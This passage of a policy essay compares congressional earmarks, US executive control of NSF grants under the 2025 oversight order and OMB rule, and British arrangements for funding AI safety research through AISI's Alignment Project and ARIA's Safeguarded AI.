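But earmarks don't spread the money much more widely than competition does. By 2000, ten universities had received a quarter of all academic earmarks, and 35 had received more than half. Some of the biggest recipients were outside the traditional elite, including the universities of Hawaii and Alaska, but the AAU's leading research universities received 28 percent of the money between 1980 and 1996. The states with the least research funding received relatively few earmarks, according to Issues in Science and Technology.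 The exception was West Virginia, whose senator, Robert Byrd, chaired the Appropriations Committee.

Savage also checked whether the money helped universities compete. Between 1980 and 1996, 35 universities received at least $40 million each in earmarks. Thirteen rose in the national research rankings and ten fell. The other twelve were unranked when they received their first earmarks and stayed unranked. In a later count of the 35 biggest recipients, eight had become more competitive and eleven less.

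These discouraging counts don't show that the earmarks failed, because rankings are relative and a university can improve but still fall if others improve faster. Savage didn't compare the recipients with similar universities that had no earmarks, and some that fell might have fallen further without them. Earmarks may matter more at smaller institutions. In Payne's data, the less research-intensive universities averaged $11.5 million in federal research money in years when they had earmarks and $4.7 million in other years, while the larger research universities showed little difference. However, the totals may include the earmarks themselves, and a growing university might attract both earmarks and other federal research money.

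The results of earmarks depended heavily on how a university used the money. Two Oregon universities received large earmarks while Oregon senator Mark Hatfield chaired the Appropriations Committee. Oregon Health Sciences University invested in medical research, where NIH awards large sums through open competition, and its ranking rose. Oregon State University's ranking fell after it invested in agricultural research, which has little competed funding.

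A program that depends on one patron in Congress can also disappear when he leaves. Representative Bob Traxler of Michigan, who chaired an appropriations subcommittee, helped create a consortium for earth science information in his state. After he retired, the consortium became part of Columbia University in New York, with a much smaller budget.

The main alternative, NSF's EPSCoR set-aside, hasn't clearly solved the problem either. The program began in 1979, and 25 states were still eligible in 2022. Gigerenzer and colleagues report continuing debate over whether it has achieved its goals. The defenders are therefore right that competition favors universities that are already ahead, but earmarks are an unreliable remedy.

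### How far the argument applies to AI safety

Merit review probably works less well for AI safety than for medicine. Most of the reasons also apply to earmarks, so the case against earmarks mostly holds, though less evidence supports it.

One difficulty is finding enough independent reviewers. Suppose 60 teams apply to a competition and the agency wants eight reviews of each proposal, the number that the most reliable of the Norwegian funders would need. If each reviewer reads 15 proposals, the agency needs 32 reviewers. In a small field, many of the people who know the subject best will be applicants or will have written papers with one. Others will have worked for the AI companies whose products the research might criticize. With two reviews of each proposal, the agency needs only eight reviewers, but the result depends a lot on which eight it picks.

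Agencies can recruit reviewers from neighboring fields, such as computer security and control engineering. This reduces conflicts of interest but may create a different bias. In the medical school experiment, reviewers were harder on work close to their own. If AI researchers behave the same way, alignment proposals will look worse than they are when alignment specialists review them and generalists review everything else. The penalty for novelty could also do more harm in a young field, where researchers have fewer established methods to use.

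Reviewers may disagree about what counts as AI safety research. An engineer who wants mathematical guarantees for a self-driving car and a researcher who studies whether language models deceive their testers may each think the other's work is irrelevant. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria to reduce disagreement only slightly. NSF's 2023 call for proposals had unusually clear criteria, but legislators follow none like them when they choose earmarks.

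Productivity is harder to judge, because citations are a bad measure of safety research. A test for dangerous behavior might be valuable because three large developers run it before they release a model, even if few academics cite it. A safety paper might get thousands of citations because its method makes models more capable. A study like Payne's would therefore reveal little about whether AI safety earmarks were worth funding. Agencies could record more useful results, such as whether developers or CAISI adopted a test and whether a method still worked on the next generation of models. They would have to do this for both earmarked and competed projects to compare them fairly.

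Earmarks are usually slower than competed grants, even though collecting and reviewing proposals can take so long that the model a team wanted to study is out of date. In the process Savage describes, universities and lobbyists send their requests to members of Congress in mid-to-late February, about seven months before the fiscal year begins. Agencies then seem slow to pay out the money, judging by GAO's figures. NSF's exploratory grants, which skip outside review, are a better way to fund urgent work.

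Displacement would be more serious in AI safety than in most fields because the programs are small. A $5 million earmark is less than 0.1 percent of NSF's budget, but if Congress took it from a $20 million competition for AI safety research, the competition would lose a quarter of its funding.

The best argument for an AI safety earmark is probably that it would build capacity. Few universities have the computing power and staff to study the most capable models, and a panel might reasonably reject a team that lacks them. But the Oregon example suggests that a new laboratory helps a university most when the same field has plenty of competed money. A university that used an earmark to build an AI safety center would have few federal competitions to enter afterward, and might have to ask its senator for another earmark to keep the center open.

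## Political control of grants by the president

An agency that awards grants by competition still belongs to the executive branch, and the president chooses its leaders. If Congress gives up earmarks and leaves every award to NSF, officials who answer to the White House could pick the winners instead. Since 2025, President Trump has ordered political appointees to review individual research grants and has dismissed NSF's governing board, and the agency has left more than $1 billion of its research money unspent.

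### The August 2025 order

Trump (2025), in *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, ordered every agency that awards federal grants to bring political appointees into its decisions. Executive Order 14332 applies to discretionary grants, where an agency chooses among applicants, so it covers nearly all of NSF's research funding. Most of its substance is in four sections:

- Section 3 puts a "senior appointee" at each agency in charge of a process for reviewing calls for proposals and awards. Appointees or their designees must approve every new call. Before the agency makes an award, the review panel or program office has to discuss the applications with one of them, to check that the award fits the agency's priorities and "the national interest".
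- Section 4 tells appointees to use their own judgment and not to "routinely defer" to other people's recommendations. Peer review can continue, but only as advice. Where applicable, awards must "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities".
- Section 5 tells OMB to change the government-wide grant rules so that agencies can end discretionary grants "for convenience", including when a grant no longer serves the agency's priorities.
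- Section 6 tells agencies to add the same power to existing grants, as far as the law allows. It also asks them to make recipients justify each withdrawal of grant money in writing.

Making peer review advisory is a smaller change at NSF than it might seem, because program officers there could already pass over a highly rated proposal. But program officers are scientists or engineers responsible for the field, while a senior appointee needs no scientific training. The order's definition of "senior appointee" covers anyone the president appoints, along with certain other political staff. Because the order forbids routine deference, an appointee who approved everything the program officers recommended could be violating it.

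The order also requires only one expert to review each scientific proposal, and that expert can be the program officer. NSF normally asks for two reviews but could drop to one and still comply.

"Termination for convenience" comes from government purchasing, where it lets an agency end a contract with a contractor who has done nothing wrong. A supplier of office chairs can usually find another customer, but a university that has hired a doctoral student for a four-year alignment project will have more trouble replacing a grant, and the student may have to abandon the work. According to *Grant Slam* (2025), a note to clients from the law firm Crowell & Moring, the order is in effect an admission that most existing agreements didn't let agencies terminate grants for these reasons. Trump allowed for exceptions, including the Commerce Department's awards under the semiconductor subsidy laws,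 so a chip manufacturer's funding may be more secure than a university laboratory's.

Program officers have reason to be cautious under this system even if no appointee rejects a proposal. Appointees must review existing awards every year, and the process must include an "accountability mechanism" for the officials who selected those awards. A program officer who expects trouble over a project can recommend a different one instead.

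### The arguments about the order

The administration's main argument is accountability. Taxpayers fund the grants, and voters elect the president but have no say over NSF's staff. Trump argued that without closer oversight, agencies had wasted money on projects that most Americans wouldn't support, such as drag shows in Ecuador. The order cites an unnamed study that classified more than a quarter of NSF's new grants in 2024 as diversity, equity and inclusion or "other far-left initiatives". According to the order, other scientists can't reproduce many research results, universities spend too much grant money on overhead, and applicants who can afford expert help have an advantage.

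Trump also wants agencies to spread grants widely instead of favoring "a select group of repeat players". Defenders of earmarks have long complained about the same favoritism.

Critics see the order as a way to replace scientific judgment with political judgment. In *White House Issues Executive Order on Oversight of Federal Grants*, written for a federation of biological and medical societies, Seger (2025) calls the order the "latest attempt to subvert existing agency peer review processes" and says it gives the executive branch more influence over which projects agencies fund or terminate.

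The accountability argument is fairly strong for calls for proposals, which the public can read and Congress can object to. A president who thinks NSF should fund more work on AI security and less on social science has a reasonable claim to set that direction, within the limits of the appropriation. AI Forge, for example, began as a recommendation in the White House's AI strategy.

The argument is much weaker for individual awards. Few voters will hear that an appointee blocked an interpretability project, let alone change their vote because of it. An appointee's approval also doesn't address most of the problems the order describes. Someone without technical training is unlikely to notice that a result can't be reproduced. An agency could spread its money more widely without an appointee's review by limiting the number of proposals from each university, as AI Forge does.

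Appointees would tend to reject work on the same few subjects, and researchers would learn to stop proposing it. Their choices might still do little harm to average quality, because the studies of medical grants suggest that review panels can hardly tell a good proposal from a very good one. If an appointee rejected one of the best 20 percent of proposals and funded another from the same group, the research might turn out about as well.

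AI safety has several subjects of that kind. The order lists NSF's support for "AI-powered social media censorship tools" among its examples of harm, so an appointee might object to research on detecting AI-generated propaganda. A project on keeping AI agents under control fits the president's published priorities, but one on when the military shouldn't use AI, or one that could embarrass a company on good terms with the White House, might not. The order's ban on funding anything that would "promote anti-American values" is vague enough to cover almost any of these projects.

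### The budget office's rule

The next president could cancel the order with a signature, but a regulation is harder to undo because an agency normally has to publish a proposal and consider public comments before repealing one. On May 29, 2026, OMB and 41 other agencies proposed to rewrite the Uniform Guidance, the common procedures for managing federal grants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026).

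The rule would carry out much of the 2025 order. Political appointees would have the final say on research grants (Vergano, 2026, *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say*), and agencies could terminate active grants when their priorities changed. The rule would go further than the order in some ways. Van Deelen notes that it would limit the use of federal money for publication fees and international collaboration. Both limits could affect AI safety research, which has large communities in Britain and Canada.

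OMB's legal authority to do this is disputed. The Uniform Guidance is called "guidance" because nobody had previously read the underlying laws as letting OMB bind grant recipients directly, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements*. On July 1, Senate Democrats asked OMB to withdraw the rule, arguing that it exceeded OMB's authority and that broad discretion to terminate grants would undermine Congress's constitutional power over spending. Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026) reported that other opponents threatened to sue.

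OMB had received about 497,000 comments when the comment period closed in July. That number shows the strength of the opposition more than the quality of its arguments, since campaigns can generate comments in bulk. One of the better arguments concerns the rule's cost, which OMB conceded it couldn't quantify, according to the AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal from an association of biologists. A university would have to spend staff time on the new paperwork and might need reserves in case an agency canceled a grant, which would leave less for research.

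Congress then temporarily blocked the rule. The House had passed a stopgap spending bill that didn't mention the rule. Roll Call's *Senate's funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026) reported that Senate appropriators from both parties agreed in early August to add a block. The Senate passed the new version 90 to 6 and the House accepted it 370 to 48, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). Trump signed it on September 2. Section 157 bars OMB from issuing the rule, or any substantially similar one, through December 11, 2026.

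These votes are striking because Republicans controlled both chambers. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, has been especially direct. The committee published her September statement under the headline *OMB Should Not Be Involved in Agency Decisions on Grant Awards* (2026). Members of both parties may dislike the rule because it would weaken Congress's control over spending.

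The block stops the rule but doesn't repeal the 2025 order. AIBS reports that other agencies are still moving to write parts of the rule into their own policies, and it wants Congress to make clear that the block covers them too. In November, NSF removed the provisions of its own version that rested solely on OMB's proposal, but kept the rest.

If the block lapses, OMB can finish the rule whenever it is ready. OMB hasn't announced the status of its review, but it consulted tribal leaders in early November. The Stand Up for Science Foundation takes this as a sign that the work has continued, in *The Year-End Pile-Up*. A final rule generally can't take effect until 30 days after publication, so the earliest likely date is mid-January. The foundation, an advocacy group that opposes the rule, argues that the rule would make the administration's current practices harder to challenge.

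### The dismissal of the National Science Board

The National Science Board, made up of scientists, engineers and university leaders, sets NSF's policies together with the agency's director, an unusual structure for a federal agency. The board also advises Congress and the president. Its members serve staggered six-year terms, so a new president inherits most of the board and replaces it gradually.

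In April 2026 the White House dismissed all 22 sitting members. *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (Widder, 2026) reports that the seats were still empty on September 10. By then NSF had been under an acting director for 16 months and had lost about a third of its workforce since January 2025. Each of these changes removed people who might have resisted an instruction from the White House, or at least asked for it in writing.

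Widder, a longtime advocate for NSF, argues that a 2012 change made the dismissals possible. Until then the Senate had to confirm the board's members, but Congress dropped that requirement to reduce the number of appointments waiting for a vote. Few people noticed at the time, and Widder criticizes the research community for accepting a change it didn't understand.

Senate confirmation would probably have given the board's members some protection, but its effect is easy to overstate. Confirmation governs appointments rather than removals, and presidents have fired many officials whom the Senate had confirmed. Legal limits on such firings aside, the protection would probably have been indirect. Senators who had voted for the members might have defended them more vigorously, and the president would have needed the Senate's approval for replacements. That second check had not been tested as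 of September, because there were no replacements to approve. A president may also be as satisfied with an empty board as with a friendly one, since an empty board can't object to anything.

The episode shows the risk of relying on an independent board to protect an AI safety fund. If the president can remove every member in a day, the board protects the fund only while the president chooses to leave the board alone.

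### Withheld money and the 2027 budget

The president can also influence research by slowing the flow of money. Quinn (2026), in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*, reported figures from Grant Witness, a group that tracks federal awards, shortly before the fiscal year ended on September 30:

| | Mid-September 2025 | Mid-September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NSF grants awarded in the fiscal year | 8,600 | 6,200 |
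| Money committed | $8.1 billion | $6.3 billion |

In each of the four years before that, NSF had awarded more than 10,000 grants by the same date.

Estimates of the money held back range from roughly $1 billion, according to AIP, to $1.8 billion, the gap between the two years in the table. The New York Times, as quoted by Political Wire, put the figure at $1.4 billion and called the withholding an "extraordinary move" to get around Congress. Some of the shortfall could be the result of staff losses, since an agency that has lost a third of its staff will process fewer grants, but researchers waiting for a decision lose the year whatever the cause.

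NSF doesn't have to return the unspent money to the Treasury this year, Quinn notes, because Congress usually gives the agency's research account two years to commit the funds. The extra year normally keeps NSF from rushing out weak grants in September, but it also allows the administration to delay awards for a year without clearly breaking the law.

When OMB releases the money, it can also attach legally binding footnotes, and it has used them to supervise NSF's spending closely. One set of footnotes, in OpenOMB's *Research and Related Activities*, required NSF to supply a detailed spending plan within 15 days, including milestones and expected contracts. Another footnote required NSF to send OMB an updated plan before departing from the one it had submitted on June 12, 2026, more than eight months into the fiscal year. It is reasonable for OMB to ask for a spending plan, but a program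 officer who wants to move money to a promising new area of AI safety now has to fit the change into a plan that the White House's budget staff examine.

The dispute over NSF's 2027 budget is similar. The president requested about $4 billion, a House proposal would provide $7 billion, and Senate appropriators proposed $8.8 billion, slightly more than this year. Widder writes that under the president's request, NSF would fund 7 percent of grant proposals instead of 19 percent.

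A cut of that size would make political control more important. NSF can fund most of the proposals that reviewers place in the top fifth if it funds 19 percent of all proposals, but at 7 percent it would have to reject nearly two-thirds of that group. Reviewers' scores are a poor guide to choosing among these top proposals, so the choice would have to be made on other grounds, and under the 2025 order a political appointee would help make it.

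AI research would probably lose less funding than other fields. The National Science Foundation's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) treats AI as one of a few agency-wide investments, and the White House has favored AI in previous requests. An AI safety program could therefore lose its independence even if its budget isn't cut.

### How Congress has responded

The appropriations committees have defended NSF fairly consistently. Congress refused most of the White House's cuts for 2026, although NSF still ended up with somewhat less than in 2025, as Zhang (2026), in *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts*, reported. Congress has used four main tools, with mixed results:

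| Tool | What Congress did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Binding total | Gave NSF's research account as much in 2026 as in 2024 | NSF moved money between fields and left some of it unspent |
| Minimum for each field | Directed that no directorate fall more than 5 percent below 2024 | All six older directorates fell further |
| Spending-plan rules | Required agencies to report how they would divide their money | In 2025, several were late or gave no figures for many programs |
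| Ban on a specific action | Barred OMB from issuing the grant rule | OMB hasn't issued it, but the ban is temporary |

The 5 percent minimum failed. Social science lost 40 percent and biology 27 percent, according to Widder's comparison of the two years. Eos' *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets* quotes anonymous sources who told the journal Science that they suspected NSF of freeing up money for X-Labs, a new $1.5 billion program for independent research teams. X-Labs may be a good idea, but if the sources are right, NSF paid for it by overriding Congress's choice of which subjects to fund.

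Congress could strengthen the minimum by specifying each directorate's funding in the text of the act. NSF then couldn't legally shift money from biology to X-Labs. It also couldn't shift money quickly to AI safety if a new danger appeared partway through the fiscal year, unless Congress had allowed exceptions.

An agency's founding law also offers some protection. The 2027 request would cut the technology directorate by 43 percent and close the social science directorate. Widder points out that Congress created the technology directorate by law, while the social science directorate has no legal charter. CAISI, which has $10 million, also lacks a charter and is similarly vulnerable.

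The August deal left out restrictions on "pocket rescissions", in which the president asks Congress to cancel money so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before Congress has to answer. Senator Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Appropriations Committee, regretted the omission. Giving NSF less time to spend its funds would make delay harder to hide, but it would also make pocket rescissions easier.

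As of December 8, Congress hadn't passed a 2027 budget for NSF or extended the block on the grant rule. House appropriators released a bill that day to keep agencies running until March 19, 2027 (Rosenberg, 2026, *Johnson Pushes Narrow Funding Plan as Thune Races to Finalize Megabill*). It included full-year budgets only for military construction, veterans and Congress itself. Senate leaders wanted a much larger package that would also fund agencies into early 2027, but would add defense policy, farm programs and possibly health care. The two chambers' plans still conflicted (Rosenberg, 2026, *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*), and current funding was due to run out on the night of December 11.

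Neither plan would settle NSF's budget. The House and Senate bills with the $7 billion and $8.8 billion figures expire when this Congress ends in early January, so the next Congress would have to start again, probably from the same numbers. Collins and some House Democrats support extending the block on the rule. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* argues that Congress should make the block permanent instead of renewing it for a few months at a time.

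### Detailed instructions and favoritism

Congress can protect a program from the president by giving detailed instructions, but legislators also use such instructions to do favors. In June 2026 Congress saved an ocean research network that the administration wanted to cut, and Mulkey (2026), in *One federal research network got a reprieve. Others may not*, asked which other programs would also be saved. The network may well have deserved it, but influential supporters in Congress improve a research program's chances of rescue whatever its scientific value.

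Congress can limit the president's freedom to move grant money by writing precise appropriations, but these leave the agency with little to decide. An earmark is the most precise kind, and it may be the safest grant if Vought keeps his reported promise. A university that fears political interference would then have a good reason to hire a lobbyist instead of competing for a grant, so more presidential control over awards could lead to more earmarks.

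The obvious compromise is for Congress to name the amount and the subject but not the recipients. Suppose the next spending act gives NSF "$20,000,000 for research on AI safety, awarded by merit review", and suppose the president's officials dislike the program. They could try several things:

| Action | Would the wording prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Spend the money on another field | Yes, if the amount is in the act itself |
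| Delay the awards | Only until the money is close to expiring |
| Fund a convenient version of "AI safety" | Only if Congress defines the term |
| Reject particular proposals after merit review | Probably not |
| Cancel grants a year later | No |

The compromise protects well against the first of these, the method that hurt NSF's biologists and social scientists. Congress could improve it without favoring any university by adding a deadline for awards and a definition like the one in NSF's 2023 call for proposals.

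It works poorly against the last two. If NSF's reviewers and program officers recommended 40 projects at $500,000 each, an appointee could remove the five that examine how AI systems might deceive the government's own testers and replace them with five on factory robots. NSF would still spend $20 million on AI safety, and it would still have used merit review, since the 2025 order treats reviewers' recommendations as advice. A committee that checked only the amount and the subject would find nothing wrong.

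The compromise also works less well for a large shared facility, such as a national center for testing frontier AI models. If only one such facility exists, naming the subject effectively determines who gets the money, as a tailored eligibility rule does. Congress could limit this favoritism by protecting only facilities that had already won a competition, and only until their next review.

Naming amounts and subjects therefore solves most of the problem with Congress and about half of the problem with the president. It can keep the money in the field, but an appointee can still decide which of the 40 teams gets paid, or cancel the grant of a team whose results are unwelcome.

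## How Britain separates ministers from individual grants

Members of Parliament can't insert earmarks into Britain's budget, so the main political risk to a British research grant comes from ministers. Under a convention called the Haldane principle, ministers set research budgets and broad priorities while experts choose the projects. Parliament wrote a version of this principle into law in 2017, but that law doesn't cover Britain's two main government funders of AI safety research, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). AISI relies on convention and its own procedures, and ARIA has a separate statute.

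### The Haldane principle

The principle is named after Richard Haldane, a politician whose committee on the organization of government reported in 1918. The committee thought departments should run the research they needed for their own work, and a separate minister should be responsible for research of more general use. The historian David Edgerton has argued that this proposal was quite different from the modern principle, and that politicians named the modern principle after Haldane only in the 1960s.

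For decades, a minister could ignore the Haldane principle without breaking any law. Then the government proposed bringing the research councils, which fund university projects, into a single body called UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). According to a policy blog at Bournemouth University, members of the House of Lords worried about how much power this would give the minister, and the government responded with an amendment on the principle.

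Section 103 of the UK's *Higher Education and Research Act 2017* defines the Haldane principle as the idea that decisions on individual research proposals are best made after assessing their "quality and likely impact", for example through peer review. Ministers must "have regard to" the principle when they give money to the research councils, attach conditions to it or issue directions about it.

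This protection is weaker than it sounds, because a minister who must have regard to a principle has to consider it but may depart from it for a good reason. The definition also doesn't specify who makes the decision, so a minister who read the peer reviews and then chose the grants personally could claim to have followed it. President Trump's 2025 order, which lets peer review continue as advice to political appointees, would fit the British wording fairly well.

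Ministers also have broad powers under the same part of the act. They decide how much UKRI receives and on what terms, and they can divide the money among the councils. They can direct UKRI on how to allocate or spend its grant, and UKRI must comply. They must publish the total and any amount they assign to a particular council, but the section on directions does not require them to publish the directions.

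The act is stricter about Research England, the part of UKRI that gives English universities general research funding. Ministers can't frame the conditions on its funding around particular research programs or the criteria for hiring academics, and any condition must apply to all institutions or to all those of a specified type. A minister could still define a type so narrowly that only one university qualified, as American legislators can with a tailored eligibility rule.

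Ministers can steer much of the funding without touching individual proposals. In October 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised £1 billion of UKRI's money for "world-leading clusters", places where research and related businesses concentrate. UKRI would have to find the sum within its existing budget, according to *Where will the £1bn for world-leading clusters come from?* (Salmon, 2026). The science minister, Chris McDonald, told MPs that it would "clearly" not come from discovery research, which scientists propose themselves. UKRI would instead redirect money meant for government priorities and innovative companies.

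If UKRI moves £1 billion toward certain places, a laboratory elsewhere has less chance of funding, however good its proposal, even though nobody is choosing a grantee. McDonald accepted that some places would be disappointed that their cluster didn't count as nationally significant.

### Why MPs don't write earmarks

Only a minister can propose public spending in the House of Commons, under a rule that goes back to the early 18th century. Each year the government presents its spending plans, called the Estimates. MPs can vote to reduce or reject them, but can't increase a sum or move money from one purpose to another. The Estimates mostly contain broad totals for each department, and a government with a majority expects its own MPs to approve them.

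An MP who wants £1 million for an AI laboratory in Leeds therefore has no bill to add it to. The MP can question ministers, write to UKRI or campaign in the newspapers, but someone else has to agree to spend the money. This gives lobbyists less reason to approach individual MPs and more reason to approach ministers.

Ministers have local interests too. Nearly all senior ministers are MPs who represent a constituency, and their party needs to win seats in particular regions. In the British system, a few dozen ministers face the temptation to favor a place, instead of hundreds of legislators. That makes it easier to know whom to blame, but Britain has no equivalent of the American list of who requested each project.

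### The Alignment Project

Britain's government funds AI safety research mainly through three programs:

| Program | Size | Who chooses recipients | Specific legal limit on ministers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (AISI) | £27 million for about 60 projects | An expert panel and the funders | None |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants (AISI) | 20 grants of up to £200,000 | AISI, after a review run by UKRI | None |
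| Safeguarded AI (ARIA) | £59 million | ARIA's program director and leadership | Directions only for national security |

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 new partners had brought the total to £27 million, or about $36 million. That is more than three times what NSF announced for its safety competition in 2023. The project funds research on alignment and on controlling systems that may be misaligned. Unlike AI Forge, its American counterpart, it was open to universities, companies, nonprofits and independent researchers anywhere in the world. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and most projects were expected to last about a year.

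The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* describes a selection process in two stages:

1. Applicants submit a short expression of interest. AISI checks that they are eligible and judges the idea on five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness in practice, and whether the team can deliver it.
2. Shortlisted applicants spend four weeks improving the proposal with a "research sponsor", an adviser rather than a donor. A panel that doesn't include the assigned sponsors then assesses the full application.

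The fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 of them, about 1 in 8, and funded 60 of those, about 3 in 5.

AISI's timetable allowed one week for the first stage, or more than 100 applications a day. Reviewers can probably identify hopeless proposals at that speed. But they had to reject seven out of eight, which must have included some good ones, and panels are poor at ranking good proposals even when they have more time. The process spared about 700 applicants from writing a full proposal, but it also meant that most decisions were based on the short version.

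The second stage is unusual because sponsors help applicants before the funding decision. At NSF, a researcher normally gets comments on a proposal after the agency has decided. Here, an economist or mathematician who had never worked on alignment could get expert help beforehand. The fund attracted people from outside the field. One project, which involves professors at Yale and MIT, applies the economics of incentives to AI systems. Another, at Stanford, aims to make the training of AI models more predictable. It was sensible to keep sponsors off the judging panel, because they might grow attached to proposals they had helped to write.

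Successful applicants receive their money monthly in arrears, after reporting on agreed milestones. This protects taxpayers, but a small nonprofit may struggle to pay salaries while it waits. Paying in arrears also gives the government some leverage over a project after the award.

### What protects the fund from ministers

No law specifically prevents a minister from interfering in the Alignment Project. The Haldane clause covers money that ministers give to UKRI's research councils, but AISI is part of a government department. AISI has no statute of its own, much like its American equivalent.

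AISI has also moved closer to the prime minister. In July 2026 the government broke up the science department, which had housed AISI, and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Jade Leung, who had been both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, then became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce, as the Cabinet Office announced in September. Ministers are more likely to hear the findings of an institute with these connections, but what they want is also more likely to influence its work.

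The fund's procedures provide some protection. AISI published its criteria in advance, used outside experts and announced the winners, so a minister who removed a project would have to involve several people who might object. The other funders, which include the Australian and Canadian governments, UKRI, ARIA and several philanthropies, may help even more. One of them could in principle pay for a project that a British minister vetoed.

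There is no sign that ministers have chosen or blocked any award. They have announced the awards and taken credit for the program, which politicians can do without choosing the recipients.

Ministers could more easily end the fund than corrupt it. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* said in February 2026 that a second round would open that summer, but it didn't. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says, without giving a reason, that a similar program is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to run other academic grants. The change might reflect the reorganization, a shortage of money or the work of managing 60 projects. No law required anyone to explain it to Parliament. A researcher who spent the spring preparing an application for the summer lost the opportunity, just as they would have if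 a minister had rejected it.

### OpenAI's £5.6 million

The fund's corporate supporters are OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and enough for 12 average projects. Amazon and Anthropic were to provide computing, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

This is a conflict of interest because the companies sell the kinds of systems that the grantees study, and some of the research could reveal embarrassing or expensive problems. AISI also depends on the companies for early access to their models, which it tests. The conflict probably didn't affect any awards in the first round.

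OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's money doesn't influence the selection process and only lets the fund support more "already-vetted" projects. This is believable because full applications were due in October 2025, four months before the government announced OpenAI's contribution, so OpenAI had little opportunity to shape the call or the shortlist. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, helps administer the grant.

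OpenAI also has a reasonable argument for giving the money. Companies have an advantage in research that needs the newest models and enormous computing power, but not in theoretical work, where outsiders may find approaches that a company's own staff would miss. The contribution also partly corrects companies' underinvestment in safety research.

But the fund's written rules offer less protection than OpenAI's promise. Under AISI's guidance, each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". A company could use this to avoid funding a project that might embarrass it. Other funders could still fund the project, but only if they had money left. AISI also asks applicants to consider how their research fits the needs of industry or regulators. This is sensible for a program that wants developers to use its results, but it could count against a study of when companies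 shouldn't release a model at all.

The advisory board raises similar concerns about conflicts of interest. The AI Security Institute says the board's seven members "guide the direction and research focus" of the fund. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, is also on OpenAI's board, and Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that received one of the fund's 60 grants. Its grant is for a system designed to be safe because it explains the world without pursuing goals of its own. The advisers are described as guiding the fund's subject matter, not choosing recipients, and in a small field at least one of them would probably have a connection to a strong applicant. Still, the guidance for applicants doesn't explain how the fund handles such connections. NSF's 2023 rule was much clearer because it kept the donors'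 employees out of every proposal.

A second round would be harder to defend on the same terms. OpenAI's money arrived late in the first round, but next time AISI staff would know from the start which companies were paying and might hope they would pay again. Staff could then hesitate over a project that criticized OpenAI, even if nobody at the company said anything.

### AISI's smaller grants

AISI used a different procedure for its Systemic AI Safety Grants, which support research on protecting institutions and infrastructure that use AI. The 20 projects include work on AI agents in courts, wearable devices that threaten privacy, and training for union workers on the risks of AI.

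UKRI ran the review. More than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, and an expert panel assessed those, according to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. The institute then made the final selection.

AISI could therefore choose among proposals that outside experts had already approved, but it didn't pick the reviewers. If a minister had wanted to help a particular university, a different organization's reviewers would first have had to approve the university's proposal. This seems to be better protection than the Alignment Project's in-house process, although it may be slower. The external review also used about half as many reviewers as applications, which would be hard to repeat for a narrower subject such as interpretability.

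### ARIA's legal independence

Britain modeled ARIA on DARPA and its powerful program managers. The UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* gives it more independence from ministers than AISI or UKRI has:

- Ministers can give ARIA directions only when they consider it necessary or expedient for national security.
- They can't dissolve it until ten years after the act passed, and then only with the approval of both houses of Parliament.
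- The chair appoints the chief executive and other executives. Ministers chose the first chief executive, but they can veto or remove later executives only on national security grounds.

The *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), which ARIA signed with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, adds that the program portfolio will be set "by ARIA, not ministers". Unlike the act, the agreement has no legal force.

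Ministers can still influence ARIA by setting its budget and attaching conditions to the money. They also appoint the chair and most of the other non-executive board members, and can remove them on any grounds they see fit. A British minister could therefore dismiss most of ARIA's board almost as easily as the White House dismissed the National Science Board, although the executives who run the programs would keep their jobs. The effect on research would be slower, because a new chair would have to wait for a vacancy or force the chief executive out.

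ARIA's independence also makes it harder for the public to check, since it is exempt from Britain's freedom of information law. It must publish the recipients of its program funding, except where national security is involved, but outsiders may not learn why ARIA chose them.

### How Safeguarded AI changed direction

Safeguarded AI shows what a program director can do with this freedom. The £59 million program began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as "davidad", and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Its aim was to show that advanced AI could do useful work with mathematical guarantees of safety. Researchers would describe a system such as a power grid in mathematical terms and specify what must never happen to it. An AI system would then propose a way to run the grid and a proof that the proposal met the specification, and a "gatekeeper" would block anything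 that lacked a valid proof.

The original plan had three parts: software tools for writing these descriptions and checking the proofs, an £18 million award to a nonprofit that would train AI systems to use the tools, and trials in areas such as energy and clinical research.

ARIA canceled the £18 million award in November 2025, just before applications closed. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple had begun to expect that ordinary commercial models would soon have most of the abilities the award was meant to develop. Dalrymple told colleagues that the program would more likely than not select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed on a call.

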